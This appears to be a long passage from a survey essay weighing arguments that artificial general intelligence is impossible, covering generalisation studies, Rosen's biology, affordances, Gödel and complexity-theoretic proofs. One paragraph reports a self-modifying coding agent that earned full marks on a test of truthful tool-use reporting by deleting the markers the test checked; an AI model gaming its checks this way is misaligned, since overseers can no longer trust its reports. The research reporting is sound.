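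In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small artificial tasks that each required combining new words. The network learned to use new words in familiar patterns, and its error rate on the earlier type of test fell below 1%. But it did not learn to extend those patterns, and it still failed on every command that required a longer sequence of actions than any in its training.

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in small language models that they trained from scratch to transform strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moved the letters along the string. The models were always right on combinations of operations seen in training, but right only 0.01% of the time on new combinations. A little training on the new combinations improved the results. Models this small, with such uniform training,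 may be a poor guide to large ones, but the experiment shows that writing out reasoning steps does not ensure that a model has learned a general rule.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material, and cite a study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) as evidence. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another in at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely at around ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. Critics pointed out that some of the larger puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could also write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks.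 The study therefore shows that the models were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure step by step, but not that they had failed to learn it.

Taken literally, the prediction has already failed. Almost every long passage that a language model reads or writes is new, since even a few dozen words rarely occur twice in the same order. The prediction is more reasonable if it concerns new kinds of problem, but it is hard to say what counts as a new kind. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (2025) describes how a language model solved almost all of a university exam that requires students to apply general principles to unfamiliar problems. The engineers who set the exam had always taken success in it as a sign of understanding, and accepted that they now had to say the same of the model. But they also wondered whether it had learned the principles or had mainly benefited from seeing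 so many applications, a doubt that can also arise about a student who has worked through every past paper.

### Learning after training

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed once developers have finished training it, but it can still pick up a pattern from the text in front of it, which researchers call in-context learning. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, studied this with a version of the coin example. They trained networks on sequences of flips, each from a single coin that they had drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. With many different coins in the bag, the uncertainty that a well-trained network could still remove by learning more about its coin was roughly

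1/(2ℓ)

after ℓ flips, so it halved each time the number of flips doubled. When the coin was fair, the network's predictions at first got worse, because one or two flips made the coin look biased, and then improved.

In another experiment, half the sequences mentioned a "Mr. Dursley" and the other half a "Mr. Wonka". The networks learned to predict whichever name had appeared earlier in the sequence. Such training data are non-ergodic because no single sequence is typical of the whole collection, and the same is true of internet text. Riechers and colleagues argue that non-ergodicity, which was supposed to defeat machine learning, is what makes a model learn to adapt to its context. However, they tested the networks only on sequences from the same sources as the training data.

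Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) studied what happens beyond those sources. They trained networks to work out a numerical rule with eight unknown coefficients from up to 16 examples. Networks trained on a small number of rules treated every new rule as if it were one of those. When the number of training rules exceeded roughly 16,000, the networks stopped relying on memorised rules and began to infer new ones almost as well as the best statistical method.

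Natural language is a harder test. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2025) found that almost all the benefit of the book came from its example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models could use a new language, but they learned it mostly by analogy with the examples.

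What a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it. Continual learning means adding to a model's knowledge permanently. This usually requires changing the model's parameters, which can damage what it learned earlier. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a language model on new facts and then tested it on older ones. Ordinary retraining lowered its score on the older facts by 89%. When they changed only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts, the model learned just as much and the score fell by 11%.

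Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% near the beginning to 77% by the 2,000th task. The decline disappeared when the training procedure kept resetting a few little-used units. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a language model using guidance from a copy of itself that had a worked example in its prompt. The model acquired several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. These methods are still far from a lifetime of human learning. But forgetting depends on the training method, which would be surprising if forgetting followed from the mathematics of complex systems.

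Some successes with distribution shift are less impressive than they look. In 2021 OpenAI compared two image classifiers that both scored 76% on ordinary photographs. One, trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs, recognised only 25% of sketches of the same objects. The other, CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, recognised 60%. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) then trained models like CLIP on tens of millions of images with drawings and other artwork removed. Much of the advantage disappeared, which showed that CLIP had done well on sketches largely because its training data included many of them.

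This supports Landgrebe and Smith's view that a trained model is closely tied to its data. It also shows why that matters less as the data become more varied, since fewer situations are then really new to the model. Current models still do worst in situations unlike anything on record, as weather models do with storms stronger than any in their training data.

### Hurricanes, markets and traffic

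People also have to act in situations that don't quite match any past experience. They mostly get by, though imperfectly, and *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* uses this to question whether a machine would need adequate models to cope as well as people do. In his review of the book, Simon applies the point to hurricanes and stock market crashes. People have not mastered either, and their best tools for coping with hurricanes are arguably imperfect computer models.

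Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never made the argument about brains that Simon criticised. Their 2021 paper mostly supports them, because it never concludes that the brain is not a computer. But its argument about machines has the same weakness. They wrote that an artificial agent with human-level intelligence "would have to cope" with surroundings that nobody can model. This rules out such an agent only if coping requires an adequate model, which is the assumption Simon attacks.

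The same paper suggests that people manage by using trust and social norms to make each other more predictable, though it says conflicts show that predictability is still very low. People therefore cope partly by arranging the world so that they have less to predict, and a machine that operates among them can benefit from the same arrangements. A self-driving car, for example, can rely on the convention that oncoming traffic keeps to one side of the road.

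The paper applied its argument to self-driving cars and held that nobody can collect adequate training data for the dense traffic of central San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars now carry passengers in San Francisco and other American cities, and gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported that month, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

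Also in November, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Landgrebe and Smith would expect mistakes like these, since patrol cars rarely block a freeway but people readily understand what it means when they do. But the crash figures are hard to reconcile with their claim that adequate training data for city traffic cannot exist, unless "adequate" means better than what human drivers rely on.

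## Must a general intelligence be a living organism?

Some biologists think that having nothing at stake, more than any shortage of data, keeps machines from general intelligence. It makes no difference to a driverless car, for example, whether it reaches its destination. These biologists think that only an organism has problems of its own, because it has to keep itself alive, and that only something with problems of its own can work out what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

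### Cells that make their own makers

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen worked on the mathematics behind this view from the 1950s and gave his fullest account in *Life Itself* (1991). He wanted to explain how a cell keeps going while its parts wear out. Enzymes turn food into building materials, and ribosomes use those materials to replace enzymes that break down. Ribosomes break down too. If replacing them took a third kind of machinery, which also wore out, the cell would need a fourth kind to replace the third, and so on without end. A cell avoids this because its enzymes and existing ribosomes produce the parts of new ribosomes.

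Rosen took the term "efficient cause" from Aristotle, for whom the efficient cause of a statue is its sculptor. A cell takes in matter and energy from outside, but other parts of the cell make each of its working parts. Rosen therefore defined an organism as a material system that is "closed to efficient causation". A car is not closed in this sense, since its spark plugs come from a factory. Rosen argued that a system closed in this way has no complete computable model.

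Chu and Ho (2006) reconstruct Rosen's proof in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*. The proof begins with the assumption that a list of states describes a cell completely, as it would a machine. In the smallest closed system, one component, f, both turns food into products and renews the component that repairs f. If different parts of f do these two jobs, the repair component must also split in two, one piece for each part, and nothing renews one of those pieces. If the same parts do both jobs, Rosen held that the system is not a machine, because in a machine every function has its own part.

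Chu and Ho reply that real machines don't meet this condition either. A laptop's processor runs both the spelling checker and the music player. Whether a part performs a function can also depend on what surrounds it. Chu and Ho imagine two identical grids of simple computing units, one running a program and the other idle. If the program moves to the second grid, a unit in the first stops doing its old job, even though it is still the same unit. Rosen's condition therefore fails to separate cells from machines. Chu and Ho point out that this does not show that life in a computer is possible.

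The claim that organisms are closed to efficient causation may also need more evidence. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, argues that Rosen's model does not imply closure. The loop closes only if one assumes a suitable component to close it, so closure is a hypothesis for biologists to test.

Matteo Mossio and colleagues (2009) tried to compute a closed system directly. They wrote Rosen's loop as

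B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f), β = B

Here f turns food A into products B, Φ renews f, and β renews Φ. The last equation closes the loop by having a product do the renewing. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains that B must therefore be both a product and a process. The lambda calculus, a formal language for computation in which functions can act on functions, allows this, and Mossio and colleagues found an expression in it that solves the equations.

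Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, call such refutations inconclusive. They object that the solution is computable only if a computation may run forever. If every computation has to stop, they argue, the halting problem makes closure uncomputable. This objection is weak because a simulation of a living cell should keep running for as long as the cell lives, and the halting problem only rules out a general method for telling which programs will stop. Their other objection, that the equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme, is harder to dismiss. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reports that specialists still disagree about what Rosen's work implies for life in software.

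Even a sound proof that organisms are non-computable might not limit AI much. Rubin and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "non-computable": that no algorithm can generate a system's behaviour, that no formal theory can describe the system completely, and that computation can reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. Only the first directly limits what a machine can do. They attribute the first two to Rosen. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Integral Biomathics*, that inanimate systems can show any single property of an organism. If general competence is such a property, his view allows for a machine that has it.

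According to Rubin and colleagues, Rosen's model case of closure was the folding of enzymes into their working shapes. They argue that nobody can predict these shapes from the sequence of building blocks alone, and that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction program, gives only statistical approximations. But in a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom, which is accurate enough for many uses in biology.

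*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Rosen with a comparison that has the same weakness. It argues that adding parts to a machine never produces closure, just as short straight lines can approximate a curve as closely as anyone likes without ever becoming one. This may be a good reason to deny that the machine is alive, but an approximation can be good enough to use without being the real thing. Archimedes calculated π to within 0.05% by using 96-sided polygons in place of a circle.

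### An engine block and a coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, connect closure to intelligence through goals. A bacterium swims towards food to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. Because it has needs, some things around it are good for it and others are bad. An affordance is an action that something makes possible for a particular organism, as a chair makes sitting possible for a person but not for a goldfish.

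People constantly find new affordances. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block, which can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and one of its corners can crack a coconut. Knowing that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper does not tell anyone that it can open a coconut. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

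- D1. A general intelligence must be able to find and use new affordances.
- D2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
- D3. An algorithm can find only what its ontology (the objects, properties and operations that its program defines) already contains or implies.
- D4. So no algorithm can find new affordances.
- D5. So no algorithm can be a general intelligence.

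They say that giving the algorithm a body would not help. A robot might have to open a coconut when all it has is an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. By moving at random, it might discover that the block has hard, sharp corners. But it would have no way to tell that the corners matter for this task and that being able to push the block to the left does not. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck, because nothing would show it that it was getting closer.

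### What a fixed space rules out

D1 is reasonable as long as the machine only has to improvise about as well as people do. D2 is less secure, because whether someone can deduce a use depends on what else they know. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce the coconut trick from three pieces of knowledge: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They reply that a use the program could deduce this way would not be new.

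But a language model can learn all three facts from ordinary text, and no programmer has to think of combining them. A person who had never seen anyone open a coconut this way would probably rely on the same facts. If that person's solution counts as a discovery, it is hard to see why the model's would not.

To support D3, Roli and colleagues compare a program to a set of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, but only those that their shapes allow. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can make bricks and joints that no list would include.

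Written English shows why a fixed set of pieces need not be much of a limit. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible strings of 1,000 characters. Almost all are gibberish, but they include a description of every use of an engine block that anyone could explain in that length, even uses nobody will think of for another century. Given enough time, a simple program could print every string in alphabetical order. In this sense the uses can be listed in advance, although nobody can identify in advance all the strings that describe something that works.

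D3 is therefore ambiguous. If a program's ontology includes everything it could output, D3 is true, but it doesn't rule out any use that a person could write down. If the ontology includes only what programmers foresaw, D3 would rule out new uses, but it is false of programs that learn or search. A fixed range of movement doesn't rule out new uses either. A robot arm has a fixed set of joints and a human arm has a fixed set of muscles, but either can bring a coconut down on a sharp corner.

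A search can even exploit physical effects that its program does not represent. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Their program connected transistors on a real circuit board in different ways and kept the arrangements that scored best. One of the successful circuits was a radio that used the board's wiring as an aerial and picked up a signal from nearby computers. The program had only a set of switches and a score, and contained no information about radio waves.

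The difficulty is finding the rare good ideas among the useless ones. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, but the best human ideas were at least as good as the chatbots' best. This is limited evidence, because chatbots are trained on many such lists, and naming a use is easier than making it work. Yufei Tian and colleagues (2024) gave language models over 1,600 practical problems, many of which called for using everyday objects in unusual ways, and the models often suggested physically impossible steps.

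Search works better when a model makes the guesses and a separate process tests them. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. The models have learned which changes are worth trying, so their proposals are not random. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of its kind, from 1969, needed 49.

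Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to an AI agent that rewrites its own code. They kept many earlier versions, including weaker ones that might lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on a set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, they tested whether the agent reported its use of tools truthfully. One version got full marks by removing the markers that the test relied on, a use of its access to the code that nobody had wanted.

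Roli and colleagues have better evidence from artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike systems in computers and laboratories. Digital organisms in programs such as Tierra and Avida compete and evolve, some into parasites, but after a while they tend to stop growing more complex. Stepney counts open-ended adaptation among the requirements for life and reports that no virtual system has yet met them all. Unlimited invention remains an unsolved problem, but an AGI would need to be only about as inventive as people are.

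### Deciding what the problem is

AlphaEvolve starts with a problem that someone has already made precise. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that organisms have to define their problems themselves. Every problem is well defined in a small world, such as a game of chess, but organisms live in a large world where clues are scarce and often misleading, so an animal first has to work out what the problem is. They use the term "relevance realisation" for picking out what matters and so turning a vague situation into a definite problem. In July 2026 Jaeger still regarded the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI, according to the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

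They argue that no algorithm can fully do this. An algorithm that searches for what is relevant needs a range to search. Choosing that range is another search, which needs its own range, and so on without end, as in Dreyfus's regress of rules for applying rules.

This regress would paralyse organisms too if they had to search at every level. A bacterium avoids this because it inherits receptors for certain chemicals, which natural selection favoured because responding to those chemicals helped its ancestors survive. Training can end the regress for a network in much the same way, by setting parameters that give some features of a situation more weight than others. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe relevance realisation as essentially a Darwinian process, in which competing strategies succeed to different degrees. They can reply that training prepares a network only for situations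 like those in its data, but a bacterium's receptors have a similar limitation.

They also accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realisation, and claim only that no algorithm can capture all of it. But they describe organisms as limited beings in a world they cannot fully grasp, so no organism deals with all of that world either. Papert's reply to Dreyfus, that people also misjudge relevance, applies here.

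Engineers have begun to use these ideas. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory of relevance realisation into principles for organising large amounts of information for AI reasoning. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) treats affordances as something an agent infers from limited sensory information before choosing the action with the best predicted result. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes methods for robots to learn affordances themselves, as part of a model of how the world responds to their actions. This work doesn't show that machines judge relevance as well as people do, but it suggests that the difference is one of degree.

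### Life, agency and capability

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, links life to general intelligence by arguing that a system needs a drive to preserve itself to be an agent, and needs agency to have general intelligence. He thinks that if anyone ever creates an AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory. His argument combines three claims that need separate support: that machines are not alive, that they are not agents in their own right, and that they cannot be generally capable.

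The first is plausible for every machine that exists today. In 2025 researchers at Columbia University demonstrated small robots made of magnetic bars that could join together and add spare bars to themselves. One robot used an extra bar like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. But people supplied the bars, with their motors and batteries, so the robots were far from closed in Rosen's sense.

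The second claim depends on what an agent is. Roli and colleagues say an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism also acts from its own internal history. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that language models have such a history in their parameters and in the text they have already processed. This answers that point well, since a system with saved notes can respond differently to the same request on different days.

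Rubin and colleagues have a better reason for denying that such systems are agents. They acknowledge that recent AI systems have memory, use tools and respond to the results. But people still supply the objectives, hardware and electricity, and the systems' feedback loops do not rebuild the conditions that keep them running. If being an agent means acting to maintain oneself, today's AI systems are not agents, although they can pursue goals that people give them, including in harmful ways.

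Machines that cannot set their own goals might still be generally capable. Jaeger concludes otherwise because he includes the ability to set one's own goals in his definition of general intelligence. He concedes that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, and Roli and colleagues allow that AI might acquire "quite impressive and general abilities". A machine with enough of those abilities to cope with the human world would count as an AGI under Landgrebe and Smith's coping clause, wherever its goals came from. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) goes further and defines general intelligence as "work on command", which does not require a system to have goals of its own.

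Jaeger and colleagues argue that goals matter for competence because nothing can be relevant to a system if nothing is good or bad for it. Judging relevance does require a goal, but someone else can supply it. Once a person asks for an open coconut, the engine block's hard corners matter and its colour does not. Likewise, a surgeon may spend her day on patients the hospital assigned to her, choosing many smaller goals along the way, as AI systems do when they break a task into steps.

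A defender could reply that no request mentions everything that matters. Someone who asks for a coconut to be opened doesn't add that the dining table shouldn't be damaged. People fill such gaps partly because they have bodies, homes and feelings of their own. But they can also learn the needs of others who differ from them, as a vet learns what is good and bad for a snake. Machines can learn about people's needs from what people write and from corrections to earlier mistakes. They sometimes get this badly wrong, and a machine with nothing at stake may be slower to notice its errors. But whether a machine can learn to fill the gaps well enough is a question of competence, and tests can help answer it without first settling whether the machine is alive.

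Roli and colleagues acknowledge that experiments might not be able to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the account as biology, but it does not identify a task that the imitation would fail.

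## Do theorems about computation settle the question?

A theorem can rule out machines that nobody has built yet, which tests of particular machines cannot do. Critics of AGI have therefore looked for a theorem as conclusive as Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, and some defenders have cited general results to argue that AGI must be possible. The mathematics is mostly sound, and the disagreement is mainly about the extra premises needed to apply it to minds.

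### Gödel and the mathematician

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system can prove all the truths of arithmetic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program could check, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which is the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means G is true.

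Lucas argued in 1961 that this sets minds apart from machines. A machine that proves theorems works like some formal system F, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove F's sentence G. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. The mathematician is therefore not that machine, and the same reasoning applies to every other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and expected a future theory of quantum gravity to describe them. Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose still allows thinking to be a computation in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical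 model of a computer, with a finite table of instructions and unlimited memory.)

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional:

Con(F) → G

Con(F) is the statement that F is consistent. F can also prove that if Con(F) holds, then so does G. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to contain everything she would ever accept as proved, she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent, and people have no such guarantee. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed to him purely logical. In 1902, with his second volume at the printer's, he received a letter from Bertrand Russell showing that the axioms led to a contradiction.

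Penrose tried to avoid this reply in 1994. He imagined a mathematician who knows that F captures her reasoning. Since she trusts her reasoning, she infers that F proves only truths, and therefore that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so F does not capture her reasoning. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her reasoning is sound, and that it would arise whether or not she was a machine. So a mathematician could be a consistent machine without being able to prove it. Paul Benacerraf had suggested in 1967 that people might be machines but unable to discover which machines they are.

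Even a successful version of the argument would say little about AGI, because a machine can cope with the human world without proving its own Gödel sentence. People have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but this doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than everyone else. A machine also doesn't have to be consistent in what it asserts. A language model runs on reliable arithmetic, but it can still write that 7 × 8 is 54 and correct itself a line later. Gödel's theorem also hasn't prevented AI systems from proving major new theorems.

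### More functions than programs

However large a trained model is, a Turing machine must be able to run it, as Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, points out. Another argument of his concerns how few functions Turing machines can compute. A program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the shortest. Mathematicians call a collection that can be numbered in this way countable. The functions that assign 0 or 1 to every whole number are not countable. To see why, suppose that pₙ(n) is what program n outputs when its input is the number n, and define

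d(n) = 1 − pₙ(n)

whenever that output is 0 or 1, and d(n) = 0 otherwise. The function d differs from every program in the list for at least one input, so no program computes it. In fact, almost all functions are like d in having no program.

The argument against AGI also has to assume that intelligence requires a function that no program computes. The fact that there are more functions than programs is no reason to believe this. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable too, but √2 and π are computable, and so are nearly all the numbers that anyone has ever used. The functions that people can define in words are also countable, since a definition is a finite string.

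A more direct problem is that every function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program can list the answers. With 100 different symbols, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 10,000 characters. Nobody could store a list of good replies to all of them, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the obstacle is the size of the list, and counting functions does not show whether a shorter program could do the same job.

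Against Professional Philosophy's *Artificial But Not Intelligent* (2023) applies a related theorem to AI. A total function gives an answer for every input, and no algorithm can list all the total computable functions. If one could, and fₙ were the nth function on its list, then fₙ(n) + 1 would define a total computable function missing from the list. So no AI can produce a complete and error-free list of the programs that always finish. Programmers can't either, but they can write programs that they can see will finish, for example by limiting how many times a loop repeats.

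People can build programs even though no general method can predict what programs will do. Walid Saba makes this point in his 2022 review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, using the example of LISP programs that change their own behaviour as they run. Predicting such programs in general would require solving the halting problem, yet they run on ordinary computers.

### Learning in every possible world

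The no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996, concerns inputs that a learner has not seen. If A and B are any two learning methods trained on the same examples, then

Σ err(A, f) = Σ err(B, f)

The sum runs over every possible rule f that fits the examples, and err is the expected error on unseen inputs. So no method is better than any other when every rule counts equally.

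Suppose a learner has to predict rain from two clues, whether it is cloudy and whether it is windy. The clues have four combinations, and the learner has seen the outcome of three. Two rules remain, one with rain in the fourth case and one without. If both rules are equally likely, a careful forecaster and someone tossing a coin will each be right about the fourth case half the time.

Concluding from this that AGI is impossible requires assuming that our world is like a rule drawn at random from all possible rules, which it clearly isn't. A grid of 28 by 28 black or white squares can form 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, different images, and nearly all of them look like static. Photographs and handwriting are very unusual because neighbouring squares tend to match and shapes recur in different places. Image-recognition networks often exploit this by applying the same small filter across the whole picture,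 so what they learn about an edge in one corner also helps in another. This built-in preference for some patterns over others is called an inductive bias. As Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, anyone who claims that learning cannot work in our universe needs evidence about our universe.

The theorem also covers every learner, including the human brain. If it ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people. It does rule out a learner that does better than guessing in every conceivable world, but an AGI only has to cope with the one humans live in.

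### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a theorem meant to apply to human behaviour in particular. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle, but they argue that nobody can create one in practice by learning from data, because the task takes too long.

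They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something that a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

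B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. Dr. Ingenia only has to beat this chance by a small margin ε(n), and to do so with a small probability δ(n), as long as neither shrinks faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this modest task is intractable. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and a task is intractable if no tractable method for it exists. A running time of 2ⁿ grows faster than any fixed power of n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

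Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is 0 or 1, and must decide whether some efficient program of limited length always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is guaranteed that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that this problem is intractable if some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

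Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x in place of a situation and y in place of a behaviour. They could run the method many times, test each resulting program on new pairs and keep the best one. That program should clearly beat chance if a perfect program exists, but not otherwise. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" at best, and that rigorous tests will show how unlike people they are.

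Guerzhoy's *Barriers* paper identifies a gap in the step where the pairs replace human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from examples of what people do. The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function designed to hide every pattern. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on pairs from that source. The proof works if the method must succeed on every source that can be sampled efficiently, but then the proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists had known this, at least in outline, since the 1980s.

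Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. Its steps still work if Dr. Ingenia has to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Neural networks have labeled these photographs well since 2012. The same steps would even work for sorting pictures into light and dark ones, which takes a few lines of code.

Van Rooij and colleagues can defend the proof in two ways. First, according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only sources that a computer can sample efficiently, which would include human behaviour if thinking is computation. But a computer can sample a cryptographic function efficiently too. Second, human behaviour might include the hard cases because, in their view, people can think indefinitely many different thoughts and can carry out any computation with pen and paper. Guerzhoy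 replies that people have limited memories and may in practice use only a fairly small family of procedures. Someone who computed a cryptographic function by hand would probably be following published instructions, which a machine could also learn.

Van Rooij and Guest still maintain their conclusion. In a 2026 article listed on a Radboud University page, they again described AI systems as decoys and cited the theorem.

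The theorem's low standard also creates a difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues. The chance of producing a sensible 300-character reply at random is practically zero, yet language models give sensible replies most of the time, even to messages thousands of words long. This can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows as n increases without limit. But it is strong evidence that written conversation is not one of the hard cases, though they say that language on its own is too hard to learn in this way.

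### Hard in the worst case

A problem is hard in the worst case if every method is slow on some instances, even if other instances are easy. Suppose a party host has a list of conditions such as "Ann or Ben must come" and "Ben or Carla must stay away". If each condition can mention three guests, no known method quickly finds an acceptable guest list, or shows that there isn't one, for every possible set of conditions. If each mentions only two, the problem is easy. If Ann stays away, then Ben has to come, which means Carla has to stay away, and so on. If this chain ends in a contradiction, then Ann has to come.

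Every set of two-guest conditions is also an instance of the general problem, so proving that the general problem is hard does not show that a particular instance is hard. Guerzhoy uses the technical version of this example to make the same point about human behaviour. Many practical instances with longer conditions are also easy to solve. Engineers checking computer chip designs can routinely solve problems of this kind with millions of conditions, because real designs have a lot of structure.

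The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far when it infers that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI can do. Encryption, for example, depends on problems that appear to be hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones. To make a similar argument against AGI, someone would have to show that typical human behaviour is hard to learn, and say how large a situation must be before learning becomes too hard. The result of van Rooij and colleagues gives no value of n beyond which learning fails, and people deal with situations of limited size.

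Guerzhoy sees a further problem for anyone who thinks people are purely physical. Natural processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either people exist through an exponentially unlikely accident or the usual assumption about hard problems is false. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that evolution solved a different problem, because it never had to learn from samples of human behaviour. But engineers might also reach AGI by solving a different problem. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers instead of giving it solutions to copy.

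### What a large enough network can represent

Defenders of AGI have their own theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that neural networks are universal approximators. Take any continuous function f on a bounded range of inputs K (one that includes its endpoints) and any margin of error ε > 0. Some network g with a single layer of units between input and output satisfies

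|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

A simple kind of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. Ten of these units can approximate x² between 0 and 1 using ten straight segments, with an error of at most 0.0025. Twenty units cut the largest error to a quarter of that.

Universal approximation matters because some networks lack the capacity for simple tasks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with no intermediate layer cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Universal approximation removes that kind of objection for larger networks, because if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can represent it as closely as anyone likes.

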